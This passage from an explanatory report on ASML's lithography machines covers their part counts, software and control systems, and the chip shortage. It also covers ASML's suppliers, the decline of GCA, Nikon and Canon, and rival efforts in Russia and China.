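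The nominal price of a machine rose 17-fold in each of two 22-year periods, first from the early stepper to the first Twinscan, which cost $10 million in 2000 according to Design News, and then from the Twinscan to the EUV machine of 2022. Inflation was lower in the second period, so the real increase was larger.

The textbook chapter *Lithography Costs* gives a higher rate, with prices rising by an average of 17 per cent a year since the late 1970s to more than $50 million. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a starting price of $600,000, which at that rate would have passed $50 million in 2006 and reached $1.1 billion by 2026. The chapter may start from a cheaper machine, or its average may date from a period of faster growth.

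### What counts as a part?

ASML usually says an EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. Rossetti repeats that figure and also lists 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose. Zhang and Huang (2024), in *Photolithography Control System*, say a modern lithography machine has more than 50,000 parts. But Trumpf counts more than 457,000 parts in the EUV drive laser alone, according to *EUV complexity*, a note on the trade site Optics.org.

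The laser weighs about 17 tonnes, less than a tenth of the weight Rossetti gives for the whole machine, yet it supposedly has more than four times as many parts. Neither part count comes with a definition of "part", but most likely ASML counts a module as one part if a supplier delivers it complete, while Trumpf counts individual screws and electronic components. If the whole machine had as many parts per tonne as the laser, it would have almost five million.

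A part count is also a poor guide to a machine's design. In 2025 Trumpf tested a fundamentally redesigned laser for the next generation of EUV machines. According to Photonics Online (2025), it has more than 450,000 parts, practically the same number as before. And a bolt counts the same as a mirror polished to a fraction of a nanometre.

Lines of code are easier to count, but the best-known figure is old. Zhang and Huang write that a scanner's control software has more than 35 million lines. The same number appears in slides ASML presented in 2011, when most of the code was in C. If the figure was right then, it is probably too low now. In recent descriptions, ASML says only "millions of lines".

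ASML says its embedded code base has been under development for 30 years, so some of the code may serve old machine models or rarely used options. Its engineers increasingly write software models from which tools generate code, and generated code can be long without being hard to understand. But a short control algorithm may take years of experiments to get right.

Code size roughly predicts the number of errors. Muller assumes three errors per thousand lines, a rate that he says stays constant in practice while the code grows exponentially. At that rate, 35 million lines contain about 105,000 errors. Most never show up, but a change in how customers use the machines can expose the same error on many machines at once.

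Interfaces, the points where one part affects another, are closer to what engineers mean by complexity. Muller explains that they multiply as the permitted error shrinks, because designers can ignore only disturbances that are small compared with that error.

Random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In 1999, when ASML allowed a single machine 30 nm of overlay error, an extra random disturbance of 0.5 nm would have raised the total by

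√(30² + 0.5²) − 30 ≈ 0.004 nm

which nobody would have noticed. Added to an overlay error of 0.7 nm, the same disturbance raises the total to 0.86 nm, an increase of 23 per cent. Someone now has to find it and either remove it or correct for it. If 20 components matter, there are 190 pairs that might affect each other, and if 40 matter, there are 780.

Interfaces are hard to use as a measure of complexity because many appear on no drawing. Plugs and software messages are easy to list, but Muller's chart of influences on overlay also includes an unintended connection in which heat drifts from a motor into the path of a laser beam.

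The number of distinct skills may matter most to anyone trying to build such a machine, but it is the hardest to count. Job titles are a poor guide. Control Design reports that most of ASML's control engineers had trained in control theory and system analysis, while a few specialised in sensors and measurement, so the group could be counted as having one skill or three. The number of suppliers, which Winston puts at 5,100 based on ASML's annual report, is no better, since a firm that polishes the mirrors counts the same as one that sells cable ties.

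### Is it the most complex machine ever built?

By published counts, the scanner has fewer parts than the Space Shuttle or the Boeing 747-400. NASA gave the Shuttle about 2.5 million parts, and Boeing gives the 747-400 six million, half of them fasteners. By this measure, Zhang and Huang are wrong to call the scanner "the most complicated machinery ever created", as are the many others who have said much the same. But the ranking depends on how parts are counted. By Trumpf's method, the scanner would have more parts than the Shuttle and nearly as many as the 747-400.

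Comparing software doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and Huang compare the scanner's 35 million lines of code with about 17 million for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 45 million for Windows XP. The scanner's code is harder to write than its length suggests because it has to work with moving hardware and meet strict deadlines, but the same is true of aircraft software.

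The comparison also depends on what counts as one machine. If a chip factory counts, it must be more complex than any lithography machine, because it contains many of them as well as other equipment. A memory chip has billions of transistors, but it mostly repeats the same small circuit.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that few machines combine so much accuracy with so much speed. ASML says its sensors measure the wafer's position 20,000 times a second to about 60 picometres, which is less than the width of a silicon atom. That is one five-billionth of the width of a 300 mm wafer. Gravitational-wave detectors measure far smaller movements, but their mirrors hang almost still, whereas a wafer table has to accelerate at several g all day in a factory.

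### Inside the control system

Zhang and Huang, who work at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, estimate that the control system accounts for almost a third of the machine's cost and a third of its volume. The cost includes hardware, software and algorithms. A third of a $400 million machine would be about $130 million, though they don't say which machine they mean. Some of their material comes from practical experience and from colleagues in the industry, so the estimate is an informed guess. It may also understate the share of electronics, because lasers and measuring instruments contain circuits that might be counted as optics.

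Zhang and Huang describe dozens of networked processors, hundreds of actuators and hundreds of thousands of sensors. The sensor count is inconsistent with their own figure of about 50,000 parts for the whole machine. Jambekar (2014), in *Performance improvement of motion-control applications using multi-ASIP in FPGA*, a thesis written at ASML, puts both sensors and actuators in the hundreds, which is more plausible unless Zhang and Huang count something like the individual elements of image sensors.

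One central workstation coordinates dozens of subsystems, including the stages, the wafer handler, the illumination and the focus sensors. Ethernet carries the data between them, and older serial cables are used for troubleshooting and loading new software. Each subsystem has at least one processor of its own. The safety system runs on an isolated industrial controller so that a fault in the main software can't disable it.

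The machine uses many kinds of processor because its tasks run at very different speeds. Zhang and Huang give typical times:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Reading the energy of one laser pulse after the trigger | about 10 microseconds |
| One cycle of a fast servo loop | 20 microseconds |
| One cycle of an ordinary servo loop | 400 microseconds |
| Exposing one field | tens of milliseconds |
| Changing the illumination | about 3 seconds |
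| Exposing one wafer | tens of seconds |

Their rule of thumb is to use dedicated hardware for anything that needs a response within a millisecond and ordinary software for tasks that allow more than 50 milliseconds. Between those limits, the choice depends on the case. Finishing a slow task late, such as loading a wafer, reduces the machine's throughput, but if the stages, the laser pulses and the moving slit lose synchronization, the exposure fails and spoils the wafer.

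Ethernet's timing is too unpredictable to keep those in step, so a separate set of wires, the synchronisation bus, does it. A master board sends a trigger along the bus, and boards in the participating subsystems respond directly, without waiting for a program to get its turn on a processor. Optical fibre can carry the trigger over longer distances.

On the board that controls the dose of light, designers divide the work between chips. An FPGA, a chip whose internal circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, collects the signals as they arrive and manages communication. A processor designed for fast arithmetic on signals does the calculations.

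Power amplifiers sit between the processors and the motors and turn calculated numbers into currents. They have to deliver large currents with very small errors. Accelerating a 15 kg wafer table at 5 g takes about 740 newtons. If an amplifier that can deliver this force is wrong by one part in 100,000 of its full output, the table drifts by a quarter of a nanometre within a millisecond, which is more than a third of the EXE:5200B's overlay. Feedback corrects steady errors of this kind, but random noise in the current directly disturbs the table's motion.

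### Fifty microseconds of arithmetic

Voskes (2018), in *Performance Estimation of a Processor Module in the Real-Time Motion Control Platform*, describes the computers that move the stages in ASML's Twinscan machines. The computers sit outside the machine, in racks of a format developed for telephone exchanges and similar equipment. The main calculations run on P4080 processors from NXP Freescale, each with eight cores that can work in parallel. A simpler processor manages each rack. At the top level, a Linux computer with an Intel Xeon processor runs the user interface and prepares the schedules.

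ASML's engineers build a controller out of small blocks that each do one simple operation, such as filtering a signal or multiplying it by a matrix (a table of numbers). The controller for the wafer table's fine movement has 333 blocks in its time-critical part. They run on seven of the eight cores, and the last core handles background tasks.

All 333 blocks have to finish within the loop's 50-microsecond cycle. With about 48 blocks on each core, a block gets about a microsecond at most. A core also has to wait whenever one of its blocks needs a result from another core.

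An ordinary operating system decides from moment to moment which program runs next, so its timing would be unpredictable. ASML's tools instead set the order of the blocks in advance, based on how long each one takes, and keep it fixed while the loop runs. Jambekar explains that engineers can also split a block into the part that needs the newest sensor reading and the part that doesn't. The first part runs as soon as the reading arrives, so the motors get their command quickly. The processor then uses the rest of the cycle to prepare the second part for the next reading.

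By 2018 ASML wanted to double the rate to 40,000 cycles a second, which the P4080 couldn't manage without losing accuracy. Voskes tested a possible successor, the 12-core T4240. Earlier tests had run generic programs on a single core and multiplied the result, which left out the time cores spend waiting for one another. Voskes wrote test programs that imitated the real controller, including the waiting, and ran them on a test rack rather than in a scanner. The results indicated that one T4240 could either run the loop at the doubled rate or do the work of three P4080s at the old rate, but not both.

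Better models of the stage also need more arithmetic. Jambekar worked with a proposed controller that contains large state-space blocks. A block of this kind keeps a list of numbers, x, that describe the present state of the system, and updates it in every cycle:

next x = A × x + B × u

y = C × x + D × u

Here u is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and A, B, C and D are matrices. With 220 state variables, 11 inputs and 11 outputs, the four matrices have 53,361 entries. If none is zero, each cycle takes that many multiplications, or about 2.1 billion a second at 40,000 cycles per second. Designers can often make many entries zero, but the number of multiplications still grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed.

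An earlier project at ASML had run the proposed controllers entirely on an FPGA at 133,000 cycles a second, but without the supervisory software that starts, stops and reconfigures the loops. Jambekar moved only the most computationally demanding blocks to an FPGA, kept the rest on ordinary processors, and concluded that 40,000 cycles a second was achievable with the supervisory software included.

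Control Design quotes ASML's Gerard van Engelen as saying the company doesn't use off-the-shelf hardware modules and control software. Seven years later, Voskes calls the processor modules off-the-shelf. ASML may have changed its approach, or the two statements may describe different levels of the system. The processors are standard products, while the way they fit together, the schedules and nearly all the software are ASML's own.

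### Software that plans, and software that draws masks

Much of the scanner's software works outside the servo loops, scheduling when to load a wafer, swap the tables or fetch another mask, and calculating corrections from the measurements. If a calculation finishes late, the hardware has to wait. Roos's *Clearing the critical software path* describes a project by ASML and two Dutch research partners to reduce these delays. The partners built models of how the software executes, to find the calculations that hold up the machine and move them to moments when nothing depends on them.

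ASML has more than 4,000 software engineers, according to its *Byte-sized engineering*. That is more than half the size of the company's entire workforce in mid-2011. Some of these engineers work on software that ASML sells to run outside the scanner.

The most important of these products are for computational lithography, which works out what pattern to put on the mask. At a k1 of 0.8, as on the early steppers, a mask could be an enlarged copy of the intended pattern. At 0.3, the lens loses so much fine detail that square corners print round and the ends of lines come out short. Software therefore distorts the mask pattern in advance. It simulates how a candidate mask will print, compares the result with the intended pattern, shifts the edges of the shapes and repeats until the two match closely enough.

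The calculation is enormous because a full field of 26 by 33 mm contains about five trillion squares with sides of 13 nm, and a chip needs a different mask for each layer. But ordinary computer clusters do this work before the mask is made, and the scanner is not involved. Slower computers would delay a new chip design without slowing the printing of wafers.

Mask software and control software both let engineers get better performance from a given lens and stage. A scanner built to the original drawings but without its code would therefore print far worse than its optics allow.

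### Does a lithography machine need advanced chips?

A modern scanner can't work without chips, so the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022 affected ASML even though its customers make chips. In January 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, described a "daily fight" for chips. ASML's suppliers, rather than ASML itself, bought most of them. Bloomberg reports that ASML set up a team to find out which manufacturers made the missing chips and phone them to ask for help.

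ASML contributed a little to the chip shortage. According to ASML's *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration*, when the pandemic began, companies cancelled chip orders, chip makers ordered less equipment, and ASML reduced its commitments to its own suppliers. Demand then recovered faster than anyone could reverse these cuts. By early 2022, demand for ASML's machines exceeded what it could build by 40 to 50 per cent.

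The chip shortage had a real but limited effect on the supply of chip-making machines, though some commentators feared a vicious circle in which too few chips meant too few machines, and therefore too few chips. ASML still planned to ship 55 EUV machines that year. In July 2022, *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*, in Optics & Photonics News, reported that about €2.8 billion of revenue could be delayed beyond the end of the year. Part of this delay was due to accounting. To save up to a month, ASML was shipping machines before their final tests and completing the tests at the customer's factory, and it could book the revenue only after the customer accepted the machine.

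Lenses were a bottleneck as well as chips. Techzine's *ASML warns of long-term shortage of chip manufacturing machines* reports that Zeiss couldn't make enough lenses, and adding factory space for optics takes longer than supplying processors.

The missing chips were probably not advanced ones. TechSpot reported Wennink's account of companies ripping chips out of washing machines to keep their own production going, and washing machines don't use leading-edge processors. Industrial equipment depends on large numbers of cheap, older chips that control power, convert signals or connect one board to another, and one missing type can hold up a whole module.

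The history of EUV also shows that the machines don't need the newest chips. ASML had been shipping EUV machines for years before volume production with them began in 2019, so every chip in those early machines was made with older kinds of lithography. So were the processors that Voskes describes in 2018, including the T4240 that was supposed to run the stages twice as fast.

That had to be so, because no machine can depend on chips that only it can make. But replacing the P4080 with a processor a tenth as fast would force engineers to slow the servo loops or simplify the models, and overlay would get worse. EUV scanners like ASML's need chips about as advanced as those DUV machines were already making in the 2000s and 2010s.

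Old chips can cause more trouble than new ones. Hofman's history of the PAS 5500 reports that ASML has promised to service that line, first shipped in 1991, until at least 2030, but few chip makers keep a processor on sale for 40 years. ASML's job notice *Computer Systems Platform Designer* describes a role that includes finding matching replacements for standard computer parts in both new and existing machines. A replacement rarely fits without further work. Before Voskes could run any tests on the T4240, the basic software that connects a program to the processor had to be adapted, even though the old and new chips came from the same manufacturer and processor family.

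## Who makes the parts, and why did other machine makers fall behind?

Outside suppliers make about 80 per cent of what goes into an ASML machine, and each of the hardest parts comes from a single supplier. ASML decides how the parts fit together, assembles them and makes the machine work. GCA lost its lead to Nikon in the early 1980s because its steppers were less reliable and its management was busy with other products. Nikon and Canon later lost their lead to ASML and never brought an EUV machine to market, for reasons that are harder to explain.

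### What ASML buys and what it does itself

The 80 per cent figure comes from ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, and refers to the bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a machine. Of ASML's 5,100 suppliers, only about 900 provide parts or modules for its products. The other 4,200 supply whatever else a company with 44,000 employees needs. These counts don't include the suppliers' own suppliers. For example, Trumpf's EUV laser amplifies light from a much smaller laser that Access Laser supplies, according to *EUV laser amplifier system*, a note on Optics.org.

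ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and had more than 16,000 people working on it. Buying most of the parts lets the company concentrate on designing and integrating the whole machine, as Middleton explains in *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* (2023) on ASML's website.

ASML makes very few machines by the standards of most suppliers. It sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, of which Winston counts 48 as EUV systems. A company that makes one module for each EUV machine therefore makes about one a week. It may also have to go through many versions in quick succession before ASML settles on a design. Splitting the orders between two companies would leave each with 24 modules a year, and both would need the special equipment to make them. ASML says using two suppliers is often uneconomic for EUV parts.

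ASML describes its policy as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying a part from one company while making sure another could take over. It has found some alternatives. For example, the magnets in its machines used to need one particular mixture of rare-earth metals, until its engineers identified a second that does the same job. But ASML has no alternative to Zeiss for optics, and it warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

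### A stepper in modules

ASML has relied on other companies to make its parts since its first years. When it started in 1984, Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and much of their other hardware. ASML didn't have the capital to do the same, so it had to design a machine whose parts other companies could build.

That machine was the PAS 2500. Chip History's *The PAS 2500* credits the approach to Richard George, who had led the electronics work on the troubled PAS 2000. George divided the stepper into subsystems and gave each one a project leader with real authority. Frans Klaassen led the wafer stage, and Martin van den Brink led alignment and reticle handling. A separate system group oversaw the whole design. According to Chip History's *PAS 2500 Series Wafer Steppers by ASML*, the software manager, Wim Hendriksen, also brought in a language for writing system specifications from Philips's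 medical equipment business.

An error budget shows how such a division can work. Suppose a stepper may have an overlay error of 100 nm, and four subsystems contribute equally to it. If their errors are independent, each may contribute 50 nm:

√(50² + 50² + 50² + 50²) = 100

A supplier can then work towards 50 nm without knowing how the other three subsystems work. If it reaches only 60 nm, the total rises to about 105 nm, and someone has to decide whether to accept this or ask for improvement elsewhere. The calculation fails if one subsystem disturbs another, for instance by heating it. The suppliers can't see this from their own specifications, so a system group has to look for it.

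Seventeen people started work on the PAS 2500, and about 200 engineers were working on it when the first machine shipped less than two years later. Raaijmakers reports that its overlay was the best in the world. It processed 42 four-inch wafers an hour, which ASML's chief scientist considered low.

Chip History says outsourcing allowed ASML to compete profitably while selling far fewer machines than any other stepper maker. If so, ASML took years to become profitable. In 1986 it shipped only twelve machines, with 360 employees and about 5 per cent of the American market. By the end of that year it had used up $30.7 million.

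### The hardest parts

Zeiss makes all of ASML's lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. The mirrors must be so accurate that they take a long time to make. Winston writes that a standard EUV mirror takes months and a High-NA mirror about a year. Zeiss makes the final corrections with a beam of ions that removes material atom by atom. To deliver more High-NA mirrors, it must have the extra polishing and measuring equipment in place about a year ahead.

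ASML therefore helped to pay for that equipment. In November 2016 it agreed to buy 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the part of Zeiss that makes lithography optics, for €1 billion (ASML, 2016). It also promised about €220 million for research and development and €540 million for equipment and other investments over six years. The companies agreed to take these contributions into account when setting the price of the new optics, so some of the money works like an advance payment.

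Ten High-NA machines were running at customers in September 2026, so the €760 million comes to €76 million per machine. This figure will fall as Zeiss delivers more optics, but a second supplier would have to make a similar investment for only a share of the orders. It would probably also need more time than Zeiss, which had already worked with ASML for more than 30 years when they signed the agreement. High-NA entered volume production almost ten years later.

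Zeiss is the only supplier of these optics. Nikon and Canon make lenses for their own DUV machines, but they are ASML's competitors. ASML also has what it calls an exclusive arrangement with Zeiss. ASML (2017) announced that competition authorities in Germany, South Korea and China had approved the investment.

ASML depends on Trumpf for the laser that hits the tin. Trumpf says its system amplifies the laser light more than 10,000 times, from a few watts to 40 kilowatts. An amplifier this strong also boosts unwanted light, such as reflections from the tin. The pulses must also stay stable from one droplet to the next.

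ASML used to buy the laser modules from Trumpf and design the complete unit itself, with help from Trumpf's specialists. In about 2021 it handed that design work to Trumpf. According to *Cultuuromslag bij Trumpf met hulp van ASML en TNO werpt vruchten af* (2025), an article in the Dutch trade magazine Link, ASML saw little point in keeping a large team that mainly connected Trumpf's modules.

Trumpf wasn't ready for this, because its EUV business had grown from 200 to 1,500 people in a decade but still worked like a start-up. Employees solved problems by finding the right person at the coffee machine, while an overloaded advisory board delayed project decisions by months. ASML recommended outside trainers, including Gerrit Muller, who also wrote *The Waferstepper Challenge*. Three system architects from each company then designed a new generation of the laser together. This was probably the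 redesigned laser that Trumpf tested in 2025. It weighs over 20 tons and was due to enter series production in 2026.

Neither ASML nor Trumpf could easily stop working with the other, although they have no ownership ties. Trumpf is ASML's only qualified supplier of the laser, and ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners that Trumpf can sell it to.

ASML went further with the light source and bought its supplier, Cymer. In October 2012, Cymer's EUV sources delivered up to 11 W at customers' factories, enough to expose 7 wafers an hour, and could sustain 30 W in the laboratory, enough for 18. ASML needed 105 W, or 69 wafers an hour, for chip production in 2014. The rest of the scanner was much closer to ready, with an overlay of 1.3 nm.

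ASML agreed to pay €1.95 billion for Cymer, a 61 per cent premium over Cymer's average share price in the previous 30 days (ASML, 2012). The two companies had already worked together on the light source for over a year, and ASML expected a merger to bring the teams closer and simplify the supply of modules. It planned to complete the purchase around the beginning of June 2013 (ASML, 2013). After the merger, the source still didn't reach the required power on schedule, and volume production began five years later than planned.

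Cymer also made DUV light sources, with about 3,750 in use, so ASML's purchase of the company could have worried other scanner makers. ASML promised to keep supplying DUV and EUV sources to all customers on normal commercial terms. That promise would be tested if a second company began making EUV scanners.

ASML publishes less about who makes its stages and vacuum chambers. It does some of this work itself through its subsidiary ASML Berlin, which makes wafer tables and the clamps that hold wafers and masks. The subsidiary had revenue of €470.6 million in 2025, nearly all of it from its semiconductor business, which grew by 35 per cent.

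A stage has to be light but stiff, and its materials must not contaminate the mirrors. But these modules rely on machining, ceramics, magnets and motors, which many other industries also use, so a second supplier should be easier to find than one for the mirrors. It would still take time, because ASML has to teach new suppliers its requirements, and it uses special transfer teams to do this. It also sends experienced employees to work at existing suppliers, typically for four to six months.

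### Money from the customers

In 2012 ASML also persuaded its three largest customers to pay for part of its research. In the table, Samsung's figures and the totals come from one announcement (ASML, 2012), and TSMC's figures come from another (ASML, 2012). Intel's figures are the totals minus Samsung's and TSMC's.

| Customer | For research over five years | For shares | Stake in ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
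| Intel | €828 million | about €2.5 billion | 15% |
| TSMC | €276 million | €838 million | 5% |
| Samsung | €276 million | €503 million | 3% |
| Total | €1.38 billion | €3.85 billion | 23% |

ASML passed all of the €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion paid for research. Some of that was for machines that could handle 450 mm wafers, which chip makers never adopted. Even if all of it had gone to EUV, it would have covered less than a quarter of the €6 billion that ASML says it invested in the technology. People often say that customers put more than €5 billion into EUV because they add the €3.85 billion to the €1.38 billion.

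The shares also gave the customers a financial interest in ASML's success but, except in unusual circumstances, no votes. The three companies most likely to buy EUV machines had now publicly committed themselves to one manufacturer, which probably discouraged others from developing a rival machine.

### How GCA lost its lead

ASML entered a market whose leader, GCA, had just collapsed. Raaijmakers's account of GCA relies heavily on the research of Rebecca Henderson, then a Harvard doctoral student, who began studying the company's decline in 1987 and interviewed about seventy engineers, marketing managers and users of lithography machines.

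GCA's problems began while it was still growing fast. Revenue in its stepper division rose eightfold in three years, to $110 million in 1981. GCA claimed that its steppers could expose 40 to 50 wafers an hour, but customers got 15 to 20. Nineteen teams worked on the machine, each on its own subsystem. One team would make the light source more powerful, and changes by other teams would cancel much of the gain. The company had promised that new machines would be compatible with the older 4800, so its engineers kept adding to that design and never had a chance to rethink it.

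GCA lacked a group with the time and authority to improve the machine as a whole. Modular design alone can't have caused its difficulties, because the PAS 2500 also had separate teams and defined interfaces.

The service engineers suffered from the same problem. Each team sent out its own modifications, and technicians had to carry out hundreds of change orders in customers' factories. The documentation was poor, and sometimes the parts weren't available. GCA's steppers needed constant adjustment, while Nikon's could run for hours without any.

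In the mid-1980s GCA also had trouble with a new Zeiss lens, which produced good images at first but deteriorated with use. GCA was in such a hurry that it installed the lenses without checking them and shipped hundreds of steppers with faulty ones. It sent fewer than 10 per cent of the faulty lenses back for repair, so Zeiss didn't know about the problem for years. A better way of gluing the lenses solved it in early 1987. ASML used the same lens in the PAS 2500, but it had sold very few machines by then, and it survived.

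Meanwhile, GCA spent most of its research budget on products other than steppers. In 1981 steppers brought in 80 per cent of its revenue and more than all of its profit, since its other products lost money, but they received only a third of the research budget. GCA had 40 other development projects, including machines for etching and for implanting ions. It put $35 million into electron-beam lithography and at least $75 million into factory automation. In 1983 a quarter of its research money went to a division that developed robots and control systems for car and aircraft makers and earned 7 per cent of GCA's revenue.

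In 1984 GCA had record revenue of $309 million, and its management expected to sell 500 to 600 steppers the following year. Going by Raaijmakers's market figures, this was as many as all manufacturers together had sold in 1984. Then the market collapsed, and GCA sold about 100 steppers in 1985. It lost $145 million that year, partly because it had built machines that nobody bought. By early 1987 its debts exceeded its assets by $12 million.

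GCA lost its lead before the slump, as Nikon had already caught up in 1984, GCA's best year. In 1985 GCA's stepper revenue fell by 41 per cent while the number of steppers sold worldwide fell by half, so GCA didn't do noticeably worse than the market that year. It ran out of money because it had entered the slump with too many machines and too many other commitments.

GCA's engineers dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy, and they had some reason to. Ken Pynn, who ran GCA's service network, once went to repair a GCA stepper at the chip maker NEC and found that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it incorrectly. NEC's staff couldn't get it working again. Japanese colleagues told Pynn that NEC had given Nikon access to the machine.

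But copying can't explain why Nikon's machines were better. GCA's users corrected drift by hand, while Nikon's engineers had traced much of it to changes in air pressure. Nikon also made its own lenses, so its engineers understood how the optics and mechanics affected each other. American customers gave GCA confidential reports comparing the two companies' machines, but GCA's management ignored the reports and assumed Japanese chip makers were buying Nikon's steppers out of patriotism.

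Japanese chip makers had reason to want a domestic supplier, because GCA had served American customers first during the shortage of the late 1970s. *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* reports that Perkin-Elmer had also been reluctant to ship its projection aligners to Japan. By 1986 Nikon and Canon together held 70 per cent of the stepper market.

### Why Nikon and Canon have no EUV machine

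Nikon built an EUV machine, the EUV1, which it used for tests. At a symposium in 2011, Nikon presented results from the machine but said that problems with EUV infrastructure had led it to extend immersion lithography to lines of about 20 nm. It planned to continue developing EUV for 16 nm and below. A year later, Nikon's *The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision* named immersion as the company's main technology and emphasised the move to 450 mm wafers.

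Nikon was right that EUV wasn't ready, since volume production was still eight years away. Chip makers kept using immersion machines with multipatterning, as Nikon had expected. But they mostly bought these machines from ASML, which had roughly 90 per cent of the immersion market by 2025, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*. (ArF, or argon fluoride, is the gas mixture in 193 nm lasers.)

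Tom's Hardware reports that Nikon shipped 11 machines that use 193 nm light, with and without immersion, in the year to March 2024. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company sold three in fiscal 2026, none of them with immersion. Staying out of EUV therefore can't fully explain Nikon's decline, because it also lost the market it had chosen to concentrate on. Nikon now plans a new immersion machine that is compatible with ASML's systems and competes on price, with a prototype due by 2027.

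Canon chose nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned stamp into the resist instead of projecting an image. The method needs no EUV source or projection mirrors, but the stamp touches the wafer, so dust and wear are a danger again, as they were in contact printing. Fortune (2024) reports that Canon had tested the method for a decade and hoped to start shipping machines in 2024 or 2025. Koch and Patel (2025) write in *Nanoimprint Lithography* that the method could in theory match or beat EUV, but they see serious practical problems and no clear way to solve them.

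### Why do leaders lose their place?

Henderson later worked with Kim Clark, a Harvard professor, on a more general explanation, *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990). They collected the sales and development costs of lithography products from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed people throughout the industry. They divided the machines into five generations. The table shows who led each generation and how that leader did in the next.

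| Generation | Leader | Share of sales | Leader's share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt | 44% | none |
| Proximity aligners | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanning projection aligners | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First steppers | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation steppers | Nikon | 70% | |

No leader kept its place, even when the new machine used largely the same parts as the old one. Henderson and Clark argue that established companies are in danger when the parts stay largely the same but the way they work together changes. They call this architectural innovation, and distinguish it from a change in the parts themselves.

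Proximity aligners are an example. A contact aligner separates the mask from the wafer while the operator lines them up, then presses them together, so the exact gap hardly matters. A proximity aligner has to hold the gap steady during the exposure, so the mechanism that sets the gap, which is minor in a contact aligner, becomes critical. Kasper, an established maker of contact aligners, treated its proximity machine as a modified contact aligner, and it performed poorly. When Kasper's engineers examined Canon's more successful machine, they called it a copy of their own. GCA's engineers made the same mistake with Nikon's stepper a few years later.

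Henderson and Clark attribute the mistake to how companies organise themselves. A company sets up a team for each part of a successful product, and each team learns what it needs to know about the other parts and what it can ignore. When the relationships between the parts change, some of the ignored information becomes important, but nobody is responsible for noticing it.

GCA's nineteen teams fit this explanation well, but they are weaker support for it than they seem, because Henderson's research supplied both the theory and much of the evidence about GCA. The sales figures are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show only that leaders lost, not why. ASML's later record is also a problem for the theory, because EUV changed both the parts and how they fit together, yet ASML entered it as the market leader and came out with a monopoly.

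In *Increasing complexity and limits of organization in the microlithography industry*, Chuma (2006) argues that Nikon and Canon later fell behind ASML because the machines and their markets became too complex for any company to master with its own knowledge. ASML had always depended on outsiders, so it was better at combining what its suppliers, research institutes and customers knew. Making lenses and stages in the same company had helped Nikon beat GCA, but this mattered less once the important knowledge was spread over many organisations.

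This would explain why Nikon fell behind in immersion as well as EUV. But a comparison of three companies can't separate the effect of organisation from the effects of other differences, such as the quality of Zeiss's lenses. Relying on outside suppliers doesn't guarantee success either, because GCA had also bought its lenses from Zeiss and still fell behind.

*Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (Adner and Kapoor, 2010) has the broadest data, covering nine generations of lithography machines between 1962 and 2005. Adner and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of outside problem that can delay a new machine: problems with components, such as the lens and the light source, which the manufacturer has to build into the machine, and problems with complements, such as masks and resists, which the customer needs to use it.

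They find that difficult components increase the advantage of being first, because a rival has to solve the same problems before it can sell anything. Difficult complements reduce that advantage, because customers can't yet use the first company's finished machine, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime.

EUV came after the period Adner and Kapoor studied, so it can be used to test their findings. It supports their result for components, since anyone who wants to compete with ASML needs a source and mirrors that took decades to develop. Their result for complements fits Nikon's decision to wait for the infrastructure, but the delay didn't help Nikon catch up. They also find that owning suppliers becomes more useful as a technology matures. ASML did nearly the opposite, buying Cymer six years before EUV entered volume production and giving Trumpf more responsibility about two years after.

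Perkin-Elmer's projection aligners lost to steppers because steppers produced good chips more cheaply. But cost doesn't explain why Perkin-Elmer won only 10 per cent of the stepper market, since it had plenty of customers and sold steppers itself.

Luck and timing helped ASML. It had almost nothing to sell when the market collapsed in 1985, so it had no unsold machines to write off. It then survived on money from its parent companies, a bank, and the Dutch government. Without that money, its modular design would have made no difference. GCA had far more money than ASML in 1984 and wasted much of it, so a shortage of funds can't be why it first fell behind.

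Money is a much better explanation today. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, while Nikon's whole precision equipment division had sales of about €900 million in fiscal 2026. That gap is mostly a result of ASML's success, because in 1986 Nikon was the giant and customers didn't take ASML seriously. But the gap makes it very difficult for Nikon to return to EUV. ASML also owns the company that developed the light source and has an exclusive arrangement for the mirrors, so any new competitor has to find or create suppliers as well as design a machine.

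## What have attempts to build rival machines achieved?

No rival has yet shown that it can build a machine to print advanced chips in volume. Russia has begun selling a stepper with 1990s-level technology. Chinese companies have sold simple machines, mostly for packaging finished chips, and have reportedly started making immersion scanners, which chip makers still have to test. A prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen reportedly produces light but had made no working chips by December 2025.

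| Effort | What it has built | Whose parts | What it has printed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZNTC, Russia | 350 nm stepper | Russian and Belarusian, possibly others | 350 nm, by the maker's account | Official statements, a supply contract |
| SMEE, China | Machines using 365, 248 and 193 nm light | Optics and light sources from designated suppliers | Mostly packaging layers | Sales and contracts |
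| Aishengna, China | Immersion scanners, about five planned for 2026 | Chinese, with critical parts from Japan | No published results | Unnamed sources, company records |
| Shenzhen project, China | One EUV prototype | Salvaged ASML parts, Nikon and Canon components, Chinese parts | No working chips | Unnamed sources |
| Langdao Silex, China | EUV light source | 90% Chinese, by its own count | Nothing, because it is only a light source | Public display, company specifications |

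The evidence is weaker for the more advanced machines. Russia's stepper has a named customer, but nearly everything known about the Shenzhen prototype comes from anonymous sources.

### Russia's 350 nm stepper

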